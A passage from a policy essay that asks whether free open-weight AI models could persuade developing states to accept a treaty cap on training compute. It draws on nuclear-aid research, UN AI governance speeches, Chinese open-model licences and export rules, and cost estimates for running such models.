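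Researchers disagree about which countries belong among the fifteen with weapons programmes. The list Miller mainly uses includes Australia and Egypt, but Jo and Gartzke, two political scientists who compiled another list, leave both out. They regard Australia's work as part of a British project, and they exclude Egypt because it never obtained the large reactors needed to make plutonium. Excluding Egypt for that reason is a problem, because if a country counts as having a weapons programme only once it has obtained reactors, the data will show a link between the two by definition. Miller's main conclusion still holds when he uses Jo and Gartzke's list.

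Miller's disagreement with Fuhrmann is partly about what to count. Fuhrmann's data include nuclear power agreements with 24 countries that had not started building a power reactor by 2003. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) pursued weapons, according to Miller's main list. Fuhrmann can count such a country as a recipient of aid, while Miller counts it as having no energy programme. A signed agreement may be better evidence that a government was interested in nuclear technology than that it received any. Both could therefore be right about their own measures, though neither tracks exactly what technology countries received.

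### Why power stations may have restrained their owners

Miller thinks nuclear energy programmes make a bomb technically easier to build but also expose the country to pressure, because they bring in foreign companies and inspectors and give spies something to watch. He examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. The agencies underestimated the weapons programme in 15% of the assessments when the country had an energy programme and in 52% when it didn't. But assessments of countries with energy programmes were accurate only slightly more often (about 37% against 33%), because the agencies overestimated those countries' weapons programmes much more often. The declassified assessments may also be unrepresentative. The United States imposed sanctions in 29% of the years in which a country with an energy programme was pursuing weapons,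 compared with 9% for countries without one.

A country with nuclear power stations also has more to lose if a foreign supplier cuts it off. At a meeting in 1977, most Taiwanese officials said Taiwan had to accept American demands over its nuclear work, because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden's plan went wrong in a similar way, because its reactors relied on American technology, which gave the United States leverage to oppose a Swedish bomb.

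The threat of sanctions does not always work. India and Pakistan both faced American sanctions in the late 1970s, which the United States later waived because it had other priorities. But counting only the sanctions imposed can understate their effect. Participants in a roundtable that the academic forum H-Diplo/ISSF published on Miller's later book noted that leaders anticipate sanctions when they decide whether to seek the bomb, so the most effective threats may never have to be carried out.

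### From reactors to open models

Miller's reassuring result depends on suppliers being able to see what a country is doing and cut it off. Developers who release open models can do neither, so even if giving away reactors was safe, his result can't show that giving away models would be safe.

The nuclear evidence is more encouraging about hardware. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made the fuel rods that most reactors use. Chip-making is even more concentrated. A country whose hospitals ran on imported chips or subsidised cloud time would be in a position similar to Taiwan's, and might hesitate to break a compute cap. This supports pairing open models with computing that the sponsors can withdraw.

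Fuhrmann's warning about training scientists is closer to the case of open weights, since suppliers can't take back knowledge either. If civilian help tempts threatened governments to seek weapons, a release ceiling should consider what recipients might want in a later crisis as well as what they intend when they sign. But his evidence for a causal effect may suffer from the selection problem, and a model, unlike a trained physicist, can be copied by anyone.

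The nuclear studies also count only decisions by governments. Companies, criminals and students can get published weights too, and a government's promise to respect the cap does not bind a criminal in another country. The rate of weapons programmes per country-year therefore cannot be used to estimate the risk from these other users.

The size of the nuclear effect cannot be carried over to AI. At Miller's unadjusted rates, 100 countries without power reactors would start about two weapons programmes in ten years, compared with about five for 100 countries that have them. Sponsors of an AI treaty would want a similar estimate of how many more states would break the compute cap after an open model is released, but no such cap has ever existed, so there are no data to base the estimate on.

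The effects of an open release would also be harder to study than those of nuclear aid. Nuclear suppliers helped some countries and not others, so researchers had a comparison group, though a biased one. A published model becomes available everywhere on the same day. Researchers could still compare countries that have the chips to run it with countries that don't, but governments with ambitions in AI are the most likely to buy chips, so this comparison would be biased by selection too.

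## What developing states say they want

Nobody has yet offered a government open models in return for accepting a compute cap, so how governments would respond is unknown. However, their requests in United Nations discussions of AI are well documented. Most developing states want to build and shape AI as well as use it, and an open model gives them only part of that.

The broadest agreed text is the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). China led the resolution and more than 140 countries sponsored it, with American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. It was easy to agree on because it commits nobody to anything specific. The Assembly encouraged richer countries to provide more finance and training, and to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms",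 so a country that dislikes the terms can refuse. It noted both the benefits and the potential risks of open models. The preamble says that all member states should have equal opportunities to design and develop AI.

Later in 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to creating a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set up the Dialogue in August 2025 as a yearly meeting, and delegations from 163 countries came to the first session in Geneva in July 2026 (United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Automatic transcripts, which are not official records, cover ministers' speeches on the first day (United Nations' *Setting the Scene*) and the second (United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*). Most ministers had three minutes to speak on sharing AI's benefits. They were not responding to an offer, and they could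 ask for a lot without committing to anything. The speeches are therefore decent evidence of priorities but poor evidence of what a government would accept in return for signing a treaty.

At the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, 87 countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, endorsed a declaration on widening access to AI. They took note of a voluntary, non-binding charter on spreading AI's basic resources and of several other voluntary schemes. The declaration sets no limit on training and specifies no funding.

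### Using models and adapting them

In Geneva, several governments specifically asked for open models. Pakistan wanted access to them alongside shared computing, and Qatar wanted them to work in Arabic. Lesotho's deputy prime minister said open models could reduce dependency, lower costs and let countries adapt AI to their own priorities. A model trained below the cap meets this demand if it is good enough for the job and the country has the computers to run it.

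Developing states also want AI that works in local languages and conditions. Kenya's minister said many AI systems don't reflect African languages, data or context, and Guatemala asked for indigenous languages to be included. Anna Korhonen, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the meeting that the world has over 7,000 languages and current AI reflects only a handful. She added that at least 1,000 more already have the foundations they need.

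Some of this work takes very little compute. Aziz Abakirov of Kyrgyzstan's High Technology Park described an open speech model that supports more than 15 languages and runs on an ordinary laptop. Its developers trained it in six hours on eight chips. Even if those were H100s, the run would have used only about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the level at which the MIRI draft would first require approval. No cap under discussion would restrict a project like this.

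But a model's weights don't include the missing text and recordings. Lesotho argued that many African countries have plenty of data, scattered across government offices in forms developers can't use, and proposed an international framework for organising it. An open model therefore only partly meets the demand for adaptation.

In Geneva, a speaker from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a charity, asked who could still run a health ministry's diagnostic model after the grant that paid for it had ended. If it is a foreign model on a foreign cloud, he said, the donor has paid for access, not capability. Open weights help with this problem because a ministry that had downloaded them could keep running the model, provided it could pay for the machines and somebody to maintain them.

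In Barbados, a company called Amini has digitised millions of government records and keeps them on infrastructure that the government controls. Its founder said that its contracts with governments require it to train local staff and hand over the systems, usually within two or three years. An open model would not itself provide the local servers, the training or the obligation to hand over the systems.

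### Computing power, skills and money

Uganda's minister said that Africa has less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. Kenya asked for affordable computing and Namibia for shared regional centres. An open model does not meet this demand and if anything increases it, since a government that receives a large model needs somewhere to run it.

Developing states now have a security reason to want the machines that run their AI at home, or at least in several places. Stauffacher reports that attacks on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries uninvolved in the conflict. A government running an open model on its own machines would be less exposed to such disruption. But if it had enough machines to be covered by the MIRI draft, it would have to let foreign inspectors monitor them.

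The Maldives described the AI divide as a gap in people and skills as well as tools. The Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, wants support for universities, research centres and regulators instead of isolated training courses. But officials presenting a catalogue of 623 UN initiatives on AI said that tools (508) and research products (498) dominated it, with only 152 entries for training and reporting on results.

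A free model is one more tool, but it partly meets the demand for skills because it is useful for teaching. Students can examine its inner workings in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow. However, it doesn't provide money for lecturers. Stauffacher notes that higher salaries abroad draw away many of the best researchers, while local universities often lack the computing power to teach modern methods.

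Funding came up in almost every context. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in a year, and that public investment in developing countries' AI capacity was negligible by comparison. He promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* asks for a fund for computing power in the Global South, particularly in fragile states. A free model saves a government licence fees but does not provide any funding.

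A fund would make a much better members-only benefit than an open model, because its managers can decide who gets a grant. But if governments set up the Global Fund for all countries before a treaty exists, the treaty's sponsors can't use the same money to reward joining. They would have to offer more, or threaten to take away what countries already had.

Reserving benefits for members would also go against what many of these governments ask for. The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, for which Zambia spoke, wants non-discriminatory access to data and urges states not to impose unilateral economic measures that break international law. A chip embargo agreed by treaty members wouldn't strictly be unilateral, but a country subject to it might see little difference.

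### A voice in the rules and freedom to develop AI

The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, says in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that a handful of large economies can't decide the governance of AI alone. Pakistan wanted the rules written jointly by countries "already at the summit and those who've just started climbing". A treaty run by a council of two, as in the MIRI draft, is nearly the opposite of this, and no offer of a model would make up for it. Giving developing states seats on the council would cost the sponsors hardly any money, but it would require the United States and China to share control over changes to the cap.

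States that want a say in how AI is governed may also want rules for it. Eswatini's prime minister told the meeting that voluntary principles were not enough, and asked for rules that people can audit and enforce. He also said that AI systems must not determine their own growth outside clear human authority. Bahrain, with the Digital Cooperation Organization, is leading exploratory work towards a study for a global AI treaty. Neither government endorsed a compute cap, but the treaty's sponsors could reasonably approach both.

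The demand for freedom to develop AI conflicts most directly with a cap. Zambia, speaking for the Group of Friends, said that "all countries have the equal right to design, develop, deploy, and use AI". An equal right is a stronger demand than the equal opportunities in the 2024 resolution. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, predicted that the next divide would be about the capacity to shape, develop and govern the technology. The co-chairs' summary of the meeting, published in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, includes the phrase "capacity, not access alone".

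However, "developing AI" includes small projects such as training a speech model for Kyrgyz or building a crop-disease detector. Most of what a poor country's ministries and universities want to build in the next few years would fall far below even the MIRI draft's cap. Negotiators could therefore include a right to develop AI in the treaty and limit only the largest training runs. Judging by the Non-Aligned Movement's stand on uranium enrichment, some governments would object even to that limit.

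| Demand | Does a sub-cap open model meet it? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models | Yes, where the country can run them | Machines and electricity |
| Adaptation to local languages and needs | Partly | Local data and engineers |
| Domestic computing power | No | Chips, power and data centres |
| Skills | Partly | Teachers, research posts and salaries that keep people at home |
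| Money | No | Grants or cheap loans |
| A voice in the rules | No | Seats on the body that sets the cap |
| Freedom to develop advanced AI | No, and the cap restricts it | A high cap, or a date when it ends |

The table assumes that the model is the whole offer. A package like Stauffacher's, which adds shared computing and help from engineers, would meet the first five demands much better. It would do nothing for the last two, which concern power over the technology more than its benefits.

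### The ladder objection

In 1841 the German economist Friedrich List accused Britain of building up its industry behind tariffs and then urging free trade on everyone else. He compared this to climbing a ladder and kicking it away. Developing states could make the same complaint about a compute cap. American and Chinese companies trained very large models when nobody limited them, and they would keep those models, along with the customers and engineers they had gained, after the treaty stopped others from doing the same.

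People in developing countries already describe AI in terms of colonialism and dependency. CIPESA (2026), an African digital-rights organisation, published a joint civil-society statement arguing that the course of AI innovation has consolidated "neocolonial structures of development". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, records that African participants in an earlier dialogue rejected passive dependency and emphasised self-determination. A cap on training compute presented by Washington and Beijing would therefore face existing suspicion.

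Stauffacher answers that a country loses no real development by agreeing to avoid an outcome that would endanger every country's development. This argument has considerable merit. Kenya's minister complained that countries in the Global South bear risks and harms they did not create, and a catastrophe caused by someone else's model would be the worst example. A poor country would suffer from it without having shared in the profits.

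The answer fits Stauffacher's proposal, which doesn't ban large models, better than it fits a cap. A cap forbids harmless large models as well as dangerous ones. A country loses nothing by avoiding a catastrophe, but it might lose something by giving up a large medical model, and its government has to believe the danger is serious before it will accept that loss.

Even a state convinced that training above the cap is dangerous may not join the treaty, because of the free-rider problem. Lesotho, for example, might see no reason to sign, since its signature would hardly change the risk. The threat of a shared catastrophe is a stronger reason to sign for a country with many chips, whose decision could determine whether the catastrophe happens.

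List's comparison also fits a compute cap imperfectly, because a cap would stop the leaders' new training first, whereas Britain went on manufacturing and the NPT let five countries keep their bombs. India could go on training larger models until it reached the cap, and American companies would be held to the same limit. The remaining ladder complaint is mostly that the leaders would keep models above the cap that they had already trained. Miotti's ban on possessing such models would remove that advantage, though it would be very hard to enforce. With an expiry date like the one Finke recommends, latecomers would at least know that the limit was meant to be temporary.

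AI may also close off a path to growth that many developing countries have followed, which is exporting services such as call centres, transcription and junior software work. Stauffacher points out that AI systems automate these tasks first. A cap on training compute might slow the loss of those jobs by delaying stronger models. Free open models could speed it up, because the foreign companies that buy the services could download them too. A government in a country with a large outsourcing industry might therefore value the cap more than the free models.

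### Countries that may want to train large models

Stauffacher separates the wish to control infrastructure and rules at home from "capability sovereignty", the ambition to train models of the most advanced class. He thinks this ambition weakens a country's incentive to accept outside limits on safety grounds. Most non-frontier states don't have this ambition in any practical sense, but a few have the money, electricity or engineers to try.

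India is the most important of these. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes India's ambition to be a counterweight to the United States and China. In Geneva its minister of state talked about human oversight and closing the Global South's capacity gaps, much as ministers from far poorer countries did, but India's domestic programme is on a larger scale than theirs. In 2025 the Indian government gave the start-up Sarvam the use of 4,096 H100 chips for about six months to build a national language model. At the rates Scher and colleagues use, those chips could perform roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, which is 60 times the MIRI draft's cap but below a cap of 10²⁶.

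Brazil's national AI plan, launched in 2024, budgets about 23 billion reais (some $4 billion) over four years and includes a large supercomputer and models trained in Portuguese. An open model from abroad would be useful to Brazil, but it plans to have some of its own. Brazil also hosted the 2025 BRICS summit, where leaders of large emerging economies issued a statement placing the UN at the centre of AI governance.

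The Gulf states have more money and fewer people. In 2023 a state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates released Falcon 180B, an open model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the cap in the MIRI draft, which was written two years later. An open model trained below that cap and offered to the Emirates would therefore have used less training compute than one they had already released.

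Saudi Arabia's minister complained in Geneva that two countries hold 90% of the world's AI computing power, and spoke of building 6 gigawatts of capacity at home over the next few years. Kazakhstan, not usually counted among AI powers, plans a site of at least 1 gigawatt. If each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, one gigawatt could supply some 700,000 of them, which together could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under two days. Foreign companies would probably rent much of this capacity, and under a cap they could still use it to run models for customers. But even a high cap would cost the host countries the revenue from training the largest models.

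The Maldives has about half a million people on a thousand islands. Its minister said that AI was "not a race for prestige" for countries like his, and that what mattered was whether a citizen far from the capital got the same quality of service. Malawi's minister described unreliable electricity, poor connections and data that people can't afford, and said his country had to choose between accepting unacceptable risks and being left behind. A cap at any proposed level would restrict almost nothing in either country. An open model could help both, but Malawi would first need power and computers to run it.

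The offer is therefore badly matched to its recipients, because the countries better equipped to run a large model would generally lose more from a cap. A treaty could vary what it offers, for example by giving Malawi electricity, computing and teachers, and giving India a higher cap and a seat on the council. Many governments would want "capacity before compliance", as Indonesia's minister put it. Sponsors would want compliance first, and delivering computing and training in stages would be a fair compromise.

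Governments may negotiate as a bloc, however. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates all belong to the Group of 77, as do Malawi and the Maldives, so a small state could end up defending a freedom that matters mainly to the large ones. China's minister told the Geneva meeting that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or strength. If China then led a treaty with the United States, it would have to persuade the same countries to accept a limit on that right.

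## Who gives open models away today, and who can use them

A government that wants a strong open model can already download one, usually from a Chinese company, without signing a treaty. The sponsors of a compute cap would be competing with those models, so the value of their offer depends on how generous the current terms are and how long they last.

### The terms on Chinese models

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Its licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the model free of charge, with two conditions for large businesses. A firm that sells access to models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition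 applies to internal use.

A health ministry that runs K3 for its own staff therefore owes Moonshot nothing. A regional computing centre that rented K3 out to several countries might well need an agreement with the company. The technology newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

The terms are getting stricter. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the licence for the previous model, K2, added only the rule about displaying the name. *Is the Era of Commercial-Ready Chinese Open-Source LLMs Ending?*, by the blog Old Zhang's AI Learning, reports that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, forbids commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models but has kept some of the strongest closed.

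Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes a product director at Z.AI who said that open models make a company famous and bring in paying customers, and that Americans would not trust a closed service from China. China is also short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had 5% as much as the United States. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models, and lets Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to them.

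These are mostly the motives of companies that are behind. A Chinese company that overtook its American rivals would have less reason to give its best model away.

### Two Chinese offers to the Global South

The Chinese government has built a diplomatic programme around these releases. In June 2026 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a new organisation for cooperation on AI (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). That organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), began in Shanghai a month later with 29 founding members. President Xi Jinping also committed China to open-source models and to providing AI as an "international public good" (Lim and Wen, 2026, *Can China win over the world with open-weight AI models?*).

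Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to lend for roads, ports and power stations. The bank has to approve a project before it releases any money. WAICO's main benefit is access to models, and countries already had that access before they joined. A compute treaty would have the same free-rider problem.

WAICO members may soon get extra help with Chinese technology exports, a benefit that outsiders can't download as they can open models. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce promised this help for exports that members need for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The value of this help will depend on how difficult China makes exports to everyone else.

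At the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September, Xi proposed an open-source AI zone for the bloc, along with a cloud platform for industry and an alliance for training engineers. In *Before Trump Meets Xi, Look at What China Just Gave BRICS*, Khalid (2026) thinks the cloud platform matters most, because most members lack the chips and electricity to run a model for millions of people, but that it is also the part least likely to arrive on time. The zone has no terms yet, and the summit's declaration does not mention free download or adaptation.

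Neither offer asks a country to limit its training, but China may still gain influence from them. Cheung and Wang quote the law professor Zhang Huibin, who argues that countries using Chinese open models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them, which he calls using technology to carry rules. If he is right, China already gains influence by giving its models away and has less need of a treaty to get it.

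### What China might keep back

Chinese scholars are discussing which models the country should not publish. At a roundtable at the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control. Developers would only have to file general-purpose models with a regulator. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and core technology that affects national security would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid publishing any model whose weights could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Huang's rule would limit release based on a model's capabilities, and the main treaty drafts have no such limit.

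Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's July speech backed both openness and control, and concludes that the government had not yet decided how to balance them. The government took a first step on 16 October, when the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports.

The draft would ban some exports outright, including models trained on key sensitive national data and AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities. A strong general-purpose model can help with both tasks, so regulators would have to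 decide when the rules cover such a model.

Models with more than 2 trillion parameters would need a licence, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The rule would not apply to K3, which has 2.8 trillion, because it is already public. New open releases would get licences automatically, and Xinhua's account suggests that they would get them almost as soon as the company applied. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model over the internet, because the model itself would stay in China.

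So the draft would leave most open releases alone, but it gives the government a way to stop them. A commentary in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), reads it the same way. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within a week. If officials stopped granting the licences automatically, the 2-trillion-parameter line would become a crude ceiling on releases. It measures size instead of training compute or ability, and a smaller model trained for longer could be stronger than K3.

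The registration process also shows how poorly ordinary export controls fit open weights. The notice from China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), calls for the exporter to name the recipient and the destination country. A file that anyone can download has no particular recipient, so a regulator can really only decide whether to allow publication.

### American policy and the G7

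The United States has fewer legal ways to control published weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it did not cover published models. The government rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect, and as of August 2026 Cheung and Wang knew of no replacement. The government's voluntary safety reviews also appear to exclude open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

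In the summer some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for what they regarded as illicit distillation of American ones. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others responded with a public letter defending open weights. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) reports that the letter had 25 signatories on 24 July and 133 four days later. By mid-September it had more than 270, including Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

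MacCarthy thinks a ban on dangerous open models would be more effective than critics expect, because most users get their models through Hugging Face, the leading website for sharing them, or through large cloud companies, and both are subject to American law. If he is right, an American ban would also force a ministry in Jakarta to look elsewhere for the weights, perhaps on a Chinese site. He wants the United States to make safety testing a condition of access to its market for all models, open and closed. That would give suppliers of open models an inducement, whereas the treaty proposals mostly concern inducements for recipients.

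In June, the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed a more selective approach that would give "trusted partners" access to leading American models. Stan's report gives no criteria for trust. This access could be reserved for treaty members, but a country might instead earn it by being a good ally, as countries often earned nuclear cooperation, without accepting any limit on training.

### Switzerland's public model

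Apertus is the clearest case of a government-backed model with almost no conditions on its use. Its Swiss developers released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Anyone may modify it or use it commercially, though the developers ask users to apply a filter, updated every six months, that removes personal data from the model's output. The training text covered more than a thousand languages, and about 40% of it was not in English.

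A foreign ministry can use Apertus without depending on the goodwill of the US or Chinese government or a company with shareholders, but it does depend on Switzerland if it wants a better version in two years. Apertus is also far smaller than K3. To match the best Chinese releases, a treaty fund would need much more money and many more chips than the Swiss had.

### Who uses the models

According to Cheung and Wang, downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones in 2025, and the Chinese models spread quickly in Africa and Latin America. Alibaba's Qwen family passed 3 billion downloads in August 2026. Download counts overstate use because a server that downloads the same file every time it restarts is counted each time.

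The number of derivative models is somewhat better evidence, since making one requires someone to work with the original. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, reports more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face and 83,000 of Google's models. Many of these are only compressed copies, though, and the totals don't show how many come from developing countries.

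In Uganda, Sunbird AI built Sunflower, a model for the country's languages, on Alibaba's Qwen 3, but switched to Google's Gemma for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train but needed less computing power to run, fitted on phones and could handle speech, which matters where many people can't read. Munga concludes that African developers choose Chinese models for what they offer, not because they are Chinese. The switch also counts against Zhang's idea that countries that adopt Chinese models will stay with Chinese standards.

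Singapore's SEA-LION covers 13 Southeast Asian languages and is built on both Qwen and Meta's Llama. Indonesia adapted it into Sahabat-AI for public services. In Latin America, a coalition led by a Chilean research centre built Latam-GPT on Llama. A single government can easily use American, Chinese and Swiss models, so a treaty sponsor offering another would have to make it noticeably better.

These projects mostly use models much smaller than K3, but a strict cap could still affect them. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb its 14-billion-parameter version, which runs on a single chip, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is three times the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took about 9 × 10²³, just under the cap. Sunbird could keep the models it has already downloaded, but developers increasingly improve small models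 by training them on very large amounts of text, and under the MIRI cap they would soon have to stop doing so.

### Languages with little text online

Open models have been weak in many of the languages these projects care about. *IrokoBench*, a set of tests that Adelani and colleagues first published in 2024, covers reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge in 17 African languages. The best open model scored 63% as high as the best closed one, and all the models did worse in these languages than in English or French. Models have improved a great deal since, so the exact gap is out of date, but there is still little text in these languages to train on, which is the underlying problem.

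Adapting a model to a language can work well even when little text exists in that language. Sunbird reported that Sunflower understood most of Uganda's languages better than the leading general models of its time, including closed ones. This is encouraging for a treaty's sponsors, because paying people to record, transcribe and check Luganda or Quechua would cost far less than training a frontier model, and would add something that the free Chinese releases mostly lack. It would also carry very little risk, since it makes a model useful to more people without making it much better at designing weapons. However, the results would be easy to copy, so non-members could use them too.

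### Where the computers are

Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, while more than 150 had none. Khalid cites an estimate that Africa has about 0.6% of the world's data centre capacity of all kinds. Model suppliers can also run short of computing power. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions for this reason on 19 July, three days after announcing K3.

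An engineer at Z.AI told Cheung and Wang that this shortage makes it fairly safe for China to publish large models. Few people could run them at a scale that would threaten China, the engineer argued, and the one country that could, the United States, has stronger models anyway. This argument is somewhat convincing for a poor government or a lone criminal with a laptop, but less so for anyone who can rent K3 from a cloud company for a few hours. It is also awkward for a diplomat who presents the same model as a gift to the world, because the same shortage prevents people from putting it to good use.

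Countries that can't buy chips from the United States can sometimes buy them from China. Huawei announced support for K3 on its own chips the day the model's weights came out, so a government that can't get Nvidia chips could run the model on Chinese ones, though DeepSeek's founder says it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. A treaty that bound both the United States and China could cut non-members off from both sources of chips.

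### What a ministry would pay

A health ministry that wanted to run K3 for 20,000 nurses and doctors would need the full 64-chip system, because K3 has no small official version. The system would cost about $2.4 million and draw about 45 kilowatts, according to the cheaper published estimate. The other figures in the table are assumptions.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Hardware, $2.4 million spread over four years | $600,000 |
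| Electricity, with 40% extra for cooling, at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour | $83,000 |
| Repairs, networking and space, at 10% of the hardware price | $240,000 |
| Five engineers at $40,000 each | $200,000 |
| Total | $1,123,000 |

This comes to about $56 a year for each health worker, or less than $5 a month. The paid service that Dennis and colleagues priced in 2025 cost $18 a month per user. Running K3 would be cheaper for any ministry with more than about 5,200 regular users. With only 2,000 users, K3 would cost $47 a month per user, and the paid service would be cheaper.

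The machines could probably handle the load. If each person asks ten questions a day, and K3 produces 2,000 tokens for each, including its reasoning, the machines must generate 400 million tokens a day. Over eight hours that is about 14,000 a second, or 220 per chip. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its chips each generated about 1,850 tokens a second, running a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token. K3 uses 104 billion, so a similar chip might generate 650. That leaves some room for busy hours and for processing the questions, but none for a breakdown. A ministry whose hospitals relied on K3 would want a second set of machines, which would nearly double the bill.

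Answering ten million questions a day from the public, spread over sixteen hours, would take about 25 such systems, and the hardware alone would cost $60 million. A ministry on a tight budget would do well to consider smaller models first. The larger version of Apertus fits on four H100 chips, which would cost about $125,000 at the price Scher and colleagues use.

These are modest sums for a treaty's sponsors. One K3 system in each of 100 countries would cost about $112 million a year, somewhat less than the IAEA's technical cooperation programme had available in 2024. The sponsors could reserve the machines for treaty members, though under the MIRI draft members would have to accept inspectors along with them.

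### What a treaty would add and take away

As long as Chinese companies keep publishing models like K3, an open model from a treaty sponsor gives other governments little reason to join. A government that already has K3 is unlikely to accept a cap in exchange for an equally good model, and a new model trained under a strict cap would probably be worse than K3.

A treaty that bound the United States and China could change this by stopping the free releases. Companies could probably keep publishing models of about K3's size under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁴ would force them to stop, and the permitted models would become more valuable because no stronger ones would follow.

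But the recipients would notice why. Suppose that without a treaty a state would get free models worth 10 over the coming years, and that under a strict cap the old models and the permitted new ones are worth 6. As before, accepting the cap costs the state 2. (The numbers are again only illustrative.)

| Situation | Value to the state |
|---|---|
| No treaty, and strong releases continue | 10 |
| Treaty in force, state stays out | 6 |
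| Treaty in force, state joins without support | 4 |
| Treaty in force, state joins and gets support worth 3 | 7 |

Support worth 3 is enough to make the state join, because joining is then worth 7 and staying out is worth 6. The state is still worse off than if nobody had proposed the treaty. To make up the whole loss, the sponsors would have to provide support worth 6. A minister could accept the smaller package and still complain, correctly, that the two countries with the best models had taken away a free supply and were now returning part of it with conditions.

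The table leaves out the catastrophe that the treaty is meant to prevent. A government that values the extra safety at more than 3 would be better off overall with the smaller package. The extra safety doesn't give that government a reason to join, since the government would be just as safe outside the treaty, but it does answer the complaint.

The figure of 10 for a world without a treaty may also be too high, because nobody has promised that the free releases will continue. If China kept its strongest models at home for its own reasons, the state might get only 7 without a treaty, and the smaller package would leave it no worse off. A guaranteed series of releases, with money to run them, would then look much more attractive than it does today. The sponsors could also make the offer more easily if Beijing had already stopped the free releases than if they had to stop them themselves.

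## How capable a model trained below the cap can be

A new model trained under a strict cap would probably be weaker than K3 at first, but developers would keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. Finke therefore expects AI to continue improving even under a limit below what companies commonly use now. Recipients would benefit from better models, but this is a problem for the treaty because a model trained within the rules might eventually match the ones the cap was supposed to prevent.

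### Effective compute

Researchers compare models from different years by their effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods and data. If a developer can reach the same ability with a third of the compute needed a year earlier, each FLOP counts as three of the earlier year's.

Suppose efficiency grows by a factor g every year. After t years, the largest run that a fixed cap allows has an effective compute of

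cap × gᵗ

If the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and training methods become three times as efficient each year, the largest legal training run after three years would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the original methods. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023.

The threefold figure dates from 2024. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that better methods improved language models as much as doubling their compute every 5 to 14 months would have. The study covered 2012 to 2023 and left out post-training, so it describes that period better than the present.

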